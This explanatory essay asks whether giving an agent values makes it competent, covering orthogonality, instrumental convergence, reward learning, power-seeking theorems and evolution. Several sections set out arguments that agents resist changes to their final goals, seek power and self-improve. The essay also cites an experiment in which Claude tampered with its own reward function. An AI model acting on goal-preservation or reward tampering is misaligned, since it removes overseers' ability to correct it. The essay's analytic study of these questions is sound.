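# If you could set another agent's values, would it become competent at pursuing them?

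## What does it mean to set another agent's values?

An agent's values are what it pursues, as distinct from what it believes or can do. Parents try to set their children's values, AI developers try to set those of the systems they train, and people sometimes speak figuratively of evolution as having set those of animals. Here, "the designer" means whoever or whatever sets an agent's values. If the designer succeeds and the agent comes to want something, how much of the knowledge, skill and capacity needed to get it does the agent gain as a result?

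A designer could, for example, give an accountant, a newborn baby and a thermostat the same overriding goal of having a bridge across a particular river. The accountant can read, can draw up a budget and knows people on the council, but she has never worked out the load on a beam. The newborn could learn all of this in about twenty-five years, but does not yet know what a bridge or a river is. The thermostat switches a boiler on below 19 degrees and off above 21. It cannot learn, and nothing in it could represent a bridge.

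The designer probably hasn't given the thermostat a value at all. Storing the words "build the bridge" on its chip wouldn't change when the boiler goes on and off. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) notes that for an agent to have a motivation, the motivation may need to connect with the processes by which the agent decides, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A complex motivation also takes memory, so a very unintelligent system might be unable to have one.

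It is less clear how strict the test should be. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong informally says that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By that standard the thermostat does have a goal, a room at about 20 degrees, but an accountant who longs for a bridge and never gets near one does not. This makes competence part of the definition of having a goal, which partly answers the question in advance. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a looser test, in which a motivation towards some outcome favours actions that it "believes" will lead to that outcome, whether or not they do. The looser test suits the present question better. The accountant passes it on the first morning, the newborn fails it until it has some idea of a bridge, and the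 thermostat never passes.

### The parts of competence

Whether the bridge gets built depends on four things besides someone wanting it: knowledge, skill, capacity and opportunity. Knowledge includes how deep the river is and how an arch carries weight. Skill is the trained ability to do things, such as producing a sound design or running a building site. Capacity covers memory, speed of thought and a body that can do the work. These three make up the agent's competence. Opportunity lies outside the agent and includes money, a site, planning permission and a crane for hire.

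Health researchers use a similar division. *The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) explains behaviour by capability, opportunity and motivation, a split based partly on the criminal lawyer's means, opportunity and motive. Its "capability" combines knowledge and skill with physical and mental capacity. These are worth separating because an agent can have one without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but arguably still knows how to ski and could teach it. The same entry describes a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She still has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to do it now. She needs an opportunity, which more training or desire would not immediately give her.

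On the first morning, a change of values affects none of the four. The accountant knows what she knew the night before, but she now applies her budgeting skills to the cost of steel instead of company accounts.

After that first morning, her values can change her competence through what she does. Michie and colleagues note that enacting a behaviour can alter capability, opportunity and motivation. Knowledge and skill are the easiest to change, since she can enrol on an engineering course and practise. Capacity is harder to change. She can get fitter or buy a faster computer, but she can't double her memory by wanting to. Opportunity depends heavily on other people, though she can save money and lobby the council. Much of the newborn's capacity will also come from growing up, and its wishes barely affect how fast that happens. The thermostat can't become more competent through its own actions,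 because nothing it does alters its mechanism.

According to the "conditional analysis" of ability, which is much criticized but still the most prominent account of its kind, a person is able to do something just in case she would do it if she tried. New values make an agent try, but whether it would succeed if it tried was already true or false before the designer changed its values. Whether it would succeed also depends on how long it can keep trying. The accountant would fail if she tried to build a bridge this week, but she might well succeed if she tried for fifteen years and earned a degree as part of the effort. People who disagree about whether values bring competence may just have different lengths of time in mind.

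Michie and colleagues count habits and emotional responses as motivation, along with conscious goals. If a designer replaces the accountant's highest goal but leaves her habits alone, only part of her motivation has changed, and she may still take the 7:40 train to the office.

### Three powers over values

A designer can set an agent's values at different times. The designer can fix them before the agent has learned anything, as with the newborn and, figuratively, as evolution does with animals. The designer can choose the reward function, the rule that scores the agent's experience while it learns, as a dog trainer does with biscuits. Or the designer can overwrite the goal of a mature agent, as happened to the accountant overnight.

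Whether an agent would become competent at pursuing the values it is given may depend on how they are set. If its values are set before it learns anything, it has no existing skills to redirect, so it learns everything with the goal already in place, provided it can understand the goal. If the designer works through rewards, the agent's values and skills form together from the same experience, and the designer controls only the rewards. If the designer overwrites the values of an agent that has already learned, the agent keeps the knowledge and skills it built up while wanting something else, but it is unclear how much of this will help it pursue its new values.

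How hard it is to overwrite an agent's values also depends on how the agent works. Armstrong points out that if an AI's program has a separate utility function (a rule that ranks outcomes, which the rest of the program tries to maximise), a programmer could substitute a different one. He adds that many designs, including neural networks and human beings, are not built this way, and in those no single component holds the goal. A grown agent may also object to the change. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to stop others from changing its final goals (the things it wants for their own sake, as the accountant now wants the bridge), because it is more likely to achieve them if it goes on wanting them. Keeping its final goals is therefore an instrumental goal, something it wants as a means, as she might want an engineering degree. Bostrom's broader claim, instrumental convergence, is that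 agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same means.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the formal work on these questions uses the language of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns from scored experience. For example, a robot might work in a yard with a pile of planks at one end and a stream at the other. Its reward function, the rule that scores what it does, gives it a reward of 1 for laying a plank across the stream and 0 for everything else.

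The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation: at the pile, pick up a plank; with a plank in hand, head for the water. Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), measures how good a policy is by the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a short route to the stream that brings the reward in three steps is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, while a long route that brings it in five is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The better policy therefore takes the short route. Researchers call such a number the "value" of a state or an action, which is confusing here because the number is a forecast of reward and doesn't directly describe what the robot values.

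The robot can find the short route in two ways. A model-based robot has a world model, which is a store of knowledge about what follows from what. It knows that the path leads from the pile to the gate and that the gate opens on the bank, and it plans by running through these facts before it moves. A model-free robot has no world model. It has tried both turnings many times and kept a running estimate for each, 0.73 for left and 0.59 for right, and it takes the turning with the higher estimate.

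Both robots may be equally good at delivering planks, but their competence takes different forms. The map describes the yard, and it would be just as accurate if the designer wanted the planks somewhere else. The number 0.73 depends on both the yard and what the designer was rewarding. Many real systems combine the two methods.

### From reward function to values

Choosing a robot's reward function may not amount to choosing its values, though textbook wording encourages people to equate the two. Murphy writes that the agent's goal is to choose the policy that maximises expected reward. This is a good definition of the task, but it may be false as a description of what a trained agent ends up pursuing. There are two points at which the agent's values can diverge from what the designer wanted.

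A designer's goal may be impossible to express as a reward function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies which goals can be expressed this way, including when a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent does the learning. It treats a goal as a ranking of possible histories and of gambles over them, and proves that a reward depending only on the latest experience can express the goal if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory: the ranking covers every pair of options, it contains no cycles, mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison never reverses it, and for any option ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. The fifth, which concerns time, requires that putting the same experience before two possible futures scales the gap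 in value between them by a factor that depends only on that experience.

The goal "build the bridge" easily meets the theorem's conditions. "Build as much bridge as possible while keeping the expected number of injuries under a fixed limit" can fail them, because a hard limit on an average can break the rule about mixing. A reward function therefore can't express some ordinary goals. The theorem covers only what a reward function can express, not whether an agent trained on that reward will come to share the goal.

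That is the other point at which setting an agent's values can go wrong. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training an agent with reward need not make it want reward. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot drops rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that makes the robot more likely to act the same way in similar situations. The update strengthens whatever processing led to the action, and that processing was probably about rubbish and bins. The robot doesn't have to know about the button for this to work. It might later learn that the button causes the updates and still have no wish to press it, much as a person can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and choose not to take it.

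Turner adds that training an agent for reward also trains it for anything that always goes with reward. Suppose the stream is always at the north end of the yard. A robot that wants planks over water, a robot that wants planks at the north end and a robot that wants a high score will all earn the same reward in that yard, so the reward can't be used to tell them apart. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on AI motivations, makes the same point about AI systems. One that seeks reward for its own sake, one that cooperates to gain power for some unrelated goal and one with a mix of narrower aims could all end up behaving the same way.

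*When is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner later restricted his essay to model-free methods that adjust the policy directly, and even the original version made an exception for algorithms proven to reach the reward-maximising policy given enough rounds of updating. Such a proof matters in a yard with a dozen places to stand, but much less in a world where no agent can try everything even once.

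In his follow-up, TurnTrout also concedes that language models learn the concept of reward from huge amounts of text before any reward training starts, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He still thinks the evidence favors his side, citing an Anthropic experiment in which the model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That result is decent evidence about tampering but weak evidence about whether a model does its tasks because they bring reward, and he acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable test for that. Whichever side is right about a given algorithm, someone has to study the trained agent to find out what it values, because the reward function alone is not enough to tell.

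### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known claim about how goals relate to ability is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He proposes that possible agents can vary independently in intelligence and final goals, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". For example, a brilliant agent could care only about counting grains of sand. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

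Bostrom claims that the combinations are possible, and he says in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal might still be hard in practice. He does not claim, as readers sometimes infer, that an agent with a given goal will be clever about pursuing it, or that installing a goal brings intelligence with it. If the two axes are independent, a designer who changes the accountant's goal should expect her intelligence to stay the same. That intelligence would not by itself make her competent with bridges, because she may reason superbly about means and ends and still not know how a river bed affects a foundation.

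Armstrong defends the thesis but thinks it is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are so complicated that an agent might need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. He sets both kinds aside and argues only that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any other final goal. He also declines to argue that goals and intelligence vary freely over time. His claim is about which agents are possible, and it leaves open what happens to an agent after someone changes its goal.

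Both writers do mention a case where an agent's goal affects its intelligence. An agent that badly wants to be stupid or less efficient may start at any level of intelligence, but it will not stay clever for long, because it will act on that wish. The accountant's goal gives her a reason to become more capable, but it too can change her ability only through what she does.

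## Would an agent with a given goal set out to acquire the skills it needs?

The accountant who wakes up wanting to build a bridge can't design one, but she can notice this and try to learn how. If every agent did the same, a designer could set an agent's goal and leave it to acquire the skills it needs. The strongest argument for expecting this is instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent wants, it will probably get more of it if it knows more, reasons better and has more resources, so it has a reason to pursue all three.

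The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI system with a goal will tend to study its own workings and try to improve itself. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explains that self-improvement matters so much because most actions help an agent once, while a faster algorithm or a better way of learning helps with everything the agent does afterwards. He thinks this holds for neural networks, theorem provers and any other design that picks actions to reach a goal, including a robot that only wants to play chess. He also doubts that a designer could prevent self-improvement, because an agent with a built-in revulsion against editing its own program might build a second agent to run the improved program.

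Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents not only have reason to seek the same means but are likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, without needing an urge to file them.

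Three of the five instrumental goals bear directly on competence: cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Cognitive enhancement improves an agent's decisions. Information does too, so agents will tend to value many kinds of it. Better technology gets more out of the same inputs, which matters to anyone who wants to build something. An accountant who wanted to build bridges, for example, would want stronger spans from less steel. Resources are useful because an agent with good enough technology can convert them into almost anything. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it really has 32, if it had no better use for them.

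Bostrom qualifies all of this more than people who cite him tend to mention. New technology takes time to learn. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and if thinking uses a lot of resources, it may prefer to do less of it. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Similarly, if the accountant can afford a good engineer, she may sensibly get her bridge without ever learning to work out the load on a beam.

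### What knowledge is worth

Decision theory offers a more exact version of the claim that agents have reason to learn. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never lowers its expected utility by collecting free information before it chooses. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

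Suppose 10 units are behind one of two doors, nothing is behind the other, and an agent may open only one. If it has no idea which door is which, either choice has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it could find out first, it would always get 10. Finding out is therefore worth 5, and the agent should be willing to give up anything less than 5 units to do so. A tip that is right 80% of the time would raise the expected prize to 8, so it is worth up to 3. A tip that is right half the time is worth nothing because it leaves the expected prize at 5.

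Good's general result is:

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a)

The right side is the expected utility of the best act a the agent can choose without learning anything more. The left side is its expected utility if it first learns some finding e and then picks the best act given that finding, averaged over everything it might find. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen without the finding. The two sides are equal when the same act would be best whatever the agent found, in which case the information has no value.

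In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow list the proof's assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by conditionalisation, which means that when it learns something, it adopts the probabilities it previously held on the supposition that what it learned was true. It must also know in advance that it will do both. Looking must be free, meaning that it takes no money or time and forgoes no other opportunity, and it must not affect anything that the success of the agent's acts depends on. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to agents whose evidence is uncertain.

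Even with these conditions, Ahmed and Salow think the theorem may have exceptions. In one of their cases, a clock has a single hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance shows where the hand is to within one position either way. Two tickets are on sale for 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the position is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, an observer values each ticket at 50 cents and so buys neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the observer buys the "even" ticket and loses 60 cents. Wherever the hand is, a glance leads the observer to buy the losing ticket. The case assumes that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is, which Ahmed and Salow accept is far from settled.

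An agent deciding whether to study engineering has to estimate the value of information from its own beliefs, which may be badly wrong. If it gives probability p to the likelier door, it values looking at 10 × (1 − p), which is 5 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 0.9. An agent that is certain the prize is on the left sees no value in looking, even if the prize is on the right half the time. Without looking, it will win 5 on average instead of 10, and it won't have broken any of the theorem's rules.

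The theorem is also about information, but much of what the accountant lacks is skill. A skill adds an act to the list she can choose from, and adding an act can't make the best one on the list worse. So a free skill never hurts either, at least if choosing from a longer list takes no extra effort. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that this is a weak result, because the same is true of a free ability to dance the Macarena.

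Learning a real skill takes resources, and the attempt can fail. Suppose the 10 units are behind a locked door, and taking a course in lock-picking uses up 2 units. The agent has to estimate its chance of mastering the locks before it knows anything about them. If it estimates 30%, the course is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, and it should enrol. If it estimates 10%, the course is worth −1, and it should not enrol.

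Omohundro expects agents to become more like ideal reasoners over time, because irrational choices waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel without ending up better off. A self-improving agent would look for such flaws in itself before anyone exploited them. Bostrom is less sure that an agent would remove them all. If it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or has a policy of never betting, correcting a few incoherent beliefs may not be worth the effort.

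### The power-seeking theorems

Good's theorem covers one choice at a time. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues studied what most goals would lead agents to do when they act over many steps. They used finite Markov decision processes, which have a limited set of states and rules for how actions lead from one state to another. The agent can see which state it is in. They defined "power" as, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over a wide range of reward functions. States from which the agent can reach many others tend to have high power.

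Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he survives and reaches a cherry, or he survives and reaches an apple. A designer can assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in six ways. Death scores highest in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four. For each assignment that favours death, swapping death's score with the cherry's or the apple's gives two that favour survival. The general theorems rest on the same kind of counting. "Most reward functions" therefore means most ways of reshuffling the rewards, which could be very different from most of the reward functions people would write.

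The 2021 result applies only to agents that act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, which can apply to any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes to another if some reshuffling turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. If n separate reshufflings do this, and no two of them produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first. Even a procedure that picks an outcome at random qualifies when the second set is larger, but one that makes the same choice whatever its setting does not.

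The theorem's prediction depends on what the designer is reshuffling. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts on a platform and can move up, down, left or right, or jump. For an agent that takes the first move with the highest reward, at least four times as many reshuffled rewards favour the other moves as favour going down. But if every move except down were fatal, an agent that cared about where it ended up would go down the ladder under most reward functions, because almost everything it could want would require it to be alive.

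There are far more possible screens outside the game's first room than inside it, so a perfect planner with a goal about the final screen would usually leave the room. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, can't find its way out, whatever rewards the designer assigns to the game's items. Turner and Tadepalli contrast DQN with an algorithm that can explore three further rooms. That algorithm stays for the key if the key is worth more than a sword, and leaves to get the sword if the designer swaps the two rewards. The swap works because the algorithm can already reach both items.

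Turner and Tadepalli take the same view of the real world. They wrote in 2022 that training an agent was not yet dangerous because agents could not learn such complicated sequences of actions, and that an agent must be intelligent enough for a change of reward to make it seek power. AI has since become more capable, but this doesn't change the logic. A designer can use the theorem to predict the direction of a capable agent's behavior, but not to show that a goal will make an incapable agent capable.

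An earlier model of resource-gathering has a similar limit. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent divides resources among regions of a universe. If the agent doesn't care about a region, and stripping it would help elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources out of that region. If the agent does care, but only up to some amount c, the same holds once the gain elsewhere exceeds c. The theorems assume that the agent has a "cheap lunch", a plan for the region that always returns at least what the agent invests and sometimes returns more. An agent that has iron ore but doesn't know how to smelt it has no such plan.

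### Worth having or worth pursuing

Gallow thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from claiming that something would be useful to claiming that an agent is likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and he might well fail. Thorstad makes the same distinction with the example of robbing a bank. He could use the money, but he also cares about other people and the law.

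Thorstad mainly argues against a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A designer who hopes the accountant will take evening classes needs to assume far less. But learning can still get in the way of a goal. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Any time it spent improving its mind would delay the delivery, so learning would be irrational. The value of learning depends heavily on how far the goal is beyond the agent's current abilities and how much time the agent has.

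Gallow also tests the convergence thesis formally. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown, and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. He assumes that how much she likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes any other. If she has two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each.

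Gallow does find some biases, though not quite the ones on Bostrom's list. Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. The value she gives a gamble is an average over the worlds it might lead to, so a gamble is seldom her best option, while an option with a certain result can be very good or very bad. She also leans towards keeping her desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards options that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement. If anything, he suspects a slight bias against it, since Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is smarter.

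The obvious objection is that more intelligence, technology and resources give an agent more control over the future, so most agents with long-term desires would acquire them early and use them later. When readers of a draft raised objections like this, Gallow answered that his account of rationality was standard and that any disagreement should be about how he assigned probabilities to Sia's possible desires. He asked what distribution they would use instead.

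A designer who sets an agent's values can answer that question easily, because they know what the agent wants. Thorstad criticises the theorems for assuming so little about designers, and the same criticism applies to Gallow's random draw. Someone who wants a bridge likes nearly all worlds with one and dislikes nearly all worlds without one, so her desires about different worlds are closely connected. Knowing engineering would help her reach many of the worlds she likes. Gallow's result is a good reason not to expect an agent with unknown desires to study, but only a weak reason not to expect it of the accountant.

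*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a different difficulty: arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One candidate is that an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving it more likely. By that standard, a single evening class promotes the bridge if it raises the accountant's chances from 1% to 1.1%, but so would almost anything else she might do that week, and she can't do all of it.

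### Keeping the goal for long enough

If the accountant needs fifteen years to become a bridge engineer, she has to keep wanting the bridge throughout. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect a rational agent to protect its final goals. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist persuades a book-loving agent to burn books. The agent would then work against everything it had cared about, so it has good reason to guard against such changes.

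Both allow exceptions. An agent might delete part of a bulky goal that it never expects to need, or adopt a real desire for revenge because a visible threat would deter its enemies. People also choose to change their goals. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have a child, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. Gallow adds an agent that has two buttons and wants to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left. Its best policy is to press left now, even though that changes its goal.

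Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational in this sense if it has a goal and fails to take the means the goal requires. Suppose the accountant gives up her bridge goal on Tuesday. She was pursuing it on Monday and no longer has it on Tuesday, so on neither day is she failing to take the means to a goal she has. Giving it up might have been a mistake, but it would be a mistake about which ends she has reason to pursue, and the convergence thesis concerns only means.

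A reader who replied to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the forum LessWrong suggested that AIs may well have preferences that avoid the problem. An agent could judge the whole future by its current values. If such an agent predicts on Monday that dropping the goal on Tuesday will mean the bridge isn't built, then allowing the change is a bad choice by the values it holds on Monday, when it can still prevent the change. The reader thinks people are roughly like this, and that current AIs are a bit like this too.

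The reply works for agents that plan ahead in this way. It doesn't solve the timing problem for an agent that considers only the present step, but such an agent wouldn't start a fifteen-year course of study anyway. Southan, Ward and Semler are right that consistency between means and ends alone isn't enough to make an agent keep its goal, so a designer who relies on long study has to make sure that the agent cares about the future and will keep caring about it.

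Protecting a goal can also hinder learning. Omohundro warns that an agent rewriting itself might change its goals by accident and then pursue the wrong thing for the rest of its existence. He therefore expects it to study itself closely before it changes anything. A cautious agent that understands itself poorly might decide it is safest not to modify itself at all.

### From a reason to an ability

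To act on a reason to learn, an agent must know that it lacks a skill. An accountant who has spent years checking columns of figures could assume that designing bridges is the same kind of work. If she is sure of this, a course in structural engineering will look worthless to her. She also has to know that the skill can be learned. If she thinks engineers are simply born with it, she will put her chances of learning it at nearly zero and see the course as a waste of money. Finally, she has to know how to begin. She can easily look up a college and fill in a form, but a newborn can't, even though it would gain far more from an education.

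An agent that meets all these conditions already knows a good deal. Bostrom acknowledges that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would help them, which is why he mostly discusses superintelligence. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, makes a similar point with chess engines. Two very strong engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks may lead them to different answers. The convergence argument works best for agents already good at finding means to their ends, because weaker agents may have just as much to gain from learning and not see it.

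An agent doesn't have to start out very capable, though. The accountant can read, so she can find out what she is missing, and each thing she learns makes the next easier to find. Values can produce a lot of competence this way if the agent starts with some ability to learn and enough knowledge to direct its learning. It can't get that initial ability to learn by wanting it, because acting on the wish would already require some.

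The argument also supports predictions about general abilities much more than about specialised ones, because a means is convergent only if it serves a wide range of goals. Money, memory and clear thinking help with building a bridge, winning at chess and counting grains of sand. Knowing how a current scours the river bed around a pier helps with little besides building bridges and a few other structures that stand in water. Convergence therefore gives a designer reason to expect that the accountant will save money and try to think clearly, but not that she will learn about scour. She would have to discover the problem by thinking about bridges and rivers, and until she has heard of scour she has no particular reason to look it up. With enough money she could hire an engineer who knows about it, if she can tell a good engineer from a bad one who sounds confident.

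## Why did evolution not make animals want only offspring?

No known animal wants only to pass on its genes. Squirrels and people want food, warmth, company and sex, mostly without thinking about their genes. Yet if almost any goal gives an agent some reason to learn, it might seem that evolution could easily have produced a successful animal by giving it that single desire and leaving it to work out the rest. The animal would look for food and study predators because it can't breed if it starves or gets eaten.

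Such an animal would maximise what biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. This is the reproductive success of an organism's genes, counted through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives. A woman is one-half related to her child and one-quarter related to her niece, so saving two nieces who would otherwise have died counts for as much as raising one extra child of her own.

### The Evolution Fairy

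In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an "Evolution Fairy" who cares only about how many copies a gene leaves. He asks why she would make creatures who enjoy sex and go on to invent condoms. Creatures suited to her goal would have sex only to reproduce. They would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and they would give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed them. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren until they were too ill to be a net help, and would then kill themselves.

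Yudkowsky argues that a pure fitness maximiser is possible in principle. People sometimes object that a creature with no drive to eat would starve. He replies that it would eat as long as it knew that starving would end its chances of reproducing, much as a driver stops for petrol without wanting petrol for its own sake. Similarly, a creature without curiosity would still investigate things with no immediate purpose if it knew how often doing so proves useful.

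His answer depends heavily on what the creature knows. A hungry newborn feeds without knowing anything about nutrition. A newborn that wanted only descendants would need to know, before its first meal, that it will die without milk and that its mother has some. The newborn from the bridge example has the same problem, and it must also stay alive while it learns.

### Programmers, robots and leashes

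In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins had already asked how genes could control behaviour. Genes act by directing the production of proteins, and building an embryo that way takes months, but a mouse has a fraction of a second to escape an owl. Genes therefore have to provide any guidance beforehand, as a programmer does for a chess program that then plays on its own. Dawkins also uses a science-fiction story in which beings 200 light years away broadcast the plans for a computer. They can't correct the computer after someone builds it, because they won't hear about it for 200 years.

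A chess programmer can't list a reply to every position, so she writes in the rules and some general advice. Dawkins suggests that genes can do something similar with a list of rewarding things, such as a sweet taste, an orgasm, a mild temperature and a smiling child, plus a tendency to repeat whatever led to them. The animal learns the details for itself. This works while sweet things are nourishing, but fails with saccharin, which is sweet and has no food value. Dawkins thought that the logical end of this trend of leaving more to the animal would be a single instruction from the genes to "do whatever you think best to keep us alive", though he added that no species had reached that point.

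The philosopher Daniel Dennett framed this as an engineering problem. Someone who wants to see the 25th century plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. She could install the capsule at a well-supplied site, as a plant puts down roots, but someone might later build a freeway there. Or she could put it inside a giant robot that finds its own energy and walks away from danger. She will be asleep, so the robot must form its own subsidiary goals. It will compete for fuel with other people's robots and may need to ally with them. It could waste a century on a bad plan, or another robot could persuade it to stop protecting her.

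Dennett used the story to ask whether a thing that exists to serve someone else's purposes can have thoughts with a meaning of their own. He held that people are in the robot's position, as survival machines for their genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being astonished that philosophers dismissed this view as too radical, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich borrows Dawkins's language to call people "vehicles" for their genes. He compares the genes' control over a brain to a leash, which can be short or long. A driver who controls her car at every turn keeps it on a short leash. Engineers can't steer a Mars rover that way because the signals take too long, so they give it general goals and enough intelligence to pursue them. A bacterium's genes may fix its response to each condition it meets,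 while a person's genes leave far more to the brain. A longer leash helps an animal cope with conditions its ancestors never met, but it also lets the animal pursue ends that do nothing for its genes. A discussion of the book in *Prospect* gives the example of sex with contraception.

A designer who can't be present when an agent makes decisions can set in advance how it responds, what it enjoys, or what its ultimate purpose is. Animals seem to have many fixed responses and enjoy many things, but reproduction doesn't seem to be their ultimate purpose. At least four obstacles could explain this, and a designer with foresight would avoid some more easily than others.

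### Most brains can't reason that far

An animal that wanted only offspring would have a reason to eat an apple only if it could work out that sugar turns into fat, that fat would get it through the winter, that surviving the winter would let it mate in spring, and that mating would produce young in summer. Yudkowsky points out that the brains of our distant ancestors couldn't do this. An animal that likes sweetness doesn't need this reasoning, because the apple tastes good and the animal only has to learn how to get more.

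This is a convincing account of squirrels, but it covers only part of the human case. People can plan decades ahead, but for nearly all of human history they didn't know the biology they would have needed to maximise their fitness. The idea of natural selection is less than two centuries old, and inclusive fitness is newer and harder to grasp. Yudkowsky notes that chimpanzees share 95% of our genes but don't count as kin when calculating fitness, because what matters is shared variation within a breeding population. He thinks an intelligent agent that tried to maximise its fitness without detailed knowledge of this kind would fail badly.

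Yudkowsky asks why evolution didn't give people an inborn concept of fitness and a library of strategies, as a designer with foresight could have. But this knowledge would be little help to an agent that can't reason about it, so even a designer with foresight would have to make squirrels enjoy eating nuts.

### Selection can't start again

A human engineer who had just invented a planning brain could replace the old rewards with one goal and a list of facts, but natural selection depends on genetic changes that arise by chance and spread only if they do well in animals that already function. Brains had been learning from rewards such as food for millions of years before any of our ancestors could plan. When planning appeared, using it to pursue what those brains already sought was a much smaller change than rebuilding them around fitness. A half-finished rebuild could also leave an animal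 with no hunger and no knowledge that it needed to eat, and that animal would die without descendants.

This explains why a new ability ended up serving old desires, but it doesn't rule out a gradual route. Selection could slowly strengthen the wish for children, which many people already have, and leave hunger alone. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years might produce true fitness maximisers. In *Could evolution produce something truly aligned with its own optimization standards?*, an online discussion of his essay, one participant wonders whether the winners of such a long selection process would reason at all, since in a fixed environment people with the right instincts might outbreed those who spent their time thinking. Another replies that instincts are only rules of thumb, and that a clever enough reasoner should beat them if the environment is complicated.

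This explanation depends more than the other three on evolution's lack of foresight. A designer who can foresee what a change will lead to can accept a version that works badly for a while, or change many parts at once. But she still has to know which parts to change, and if she trains the agent with rewards, she too makes small adjustments to what is already there.

### Working it out costs more than wanting it

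Thinking takes time and energy, and it can go wrong. Suppose reasoning from an apple to offspring takes five steps, and an animal gets each one right 90% of the time. It gets the whole chain right only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. If a liking for sweetness leads to good food 80% of the time, an animal that simply follows that liking will eat better. It will also eat sooner, and it can manage with a smaller brain. A dragonfly could hardly carry or feed a brain able to represent fitness.

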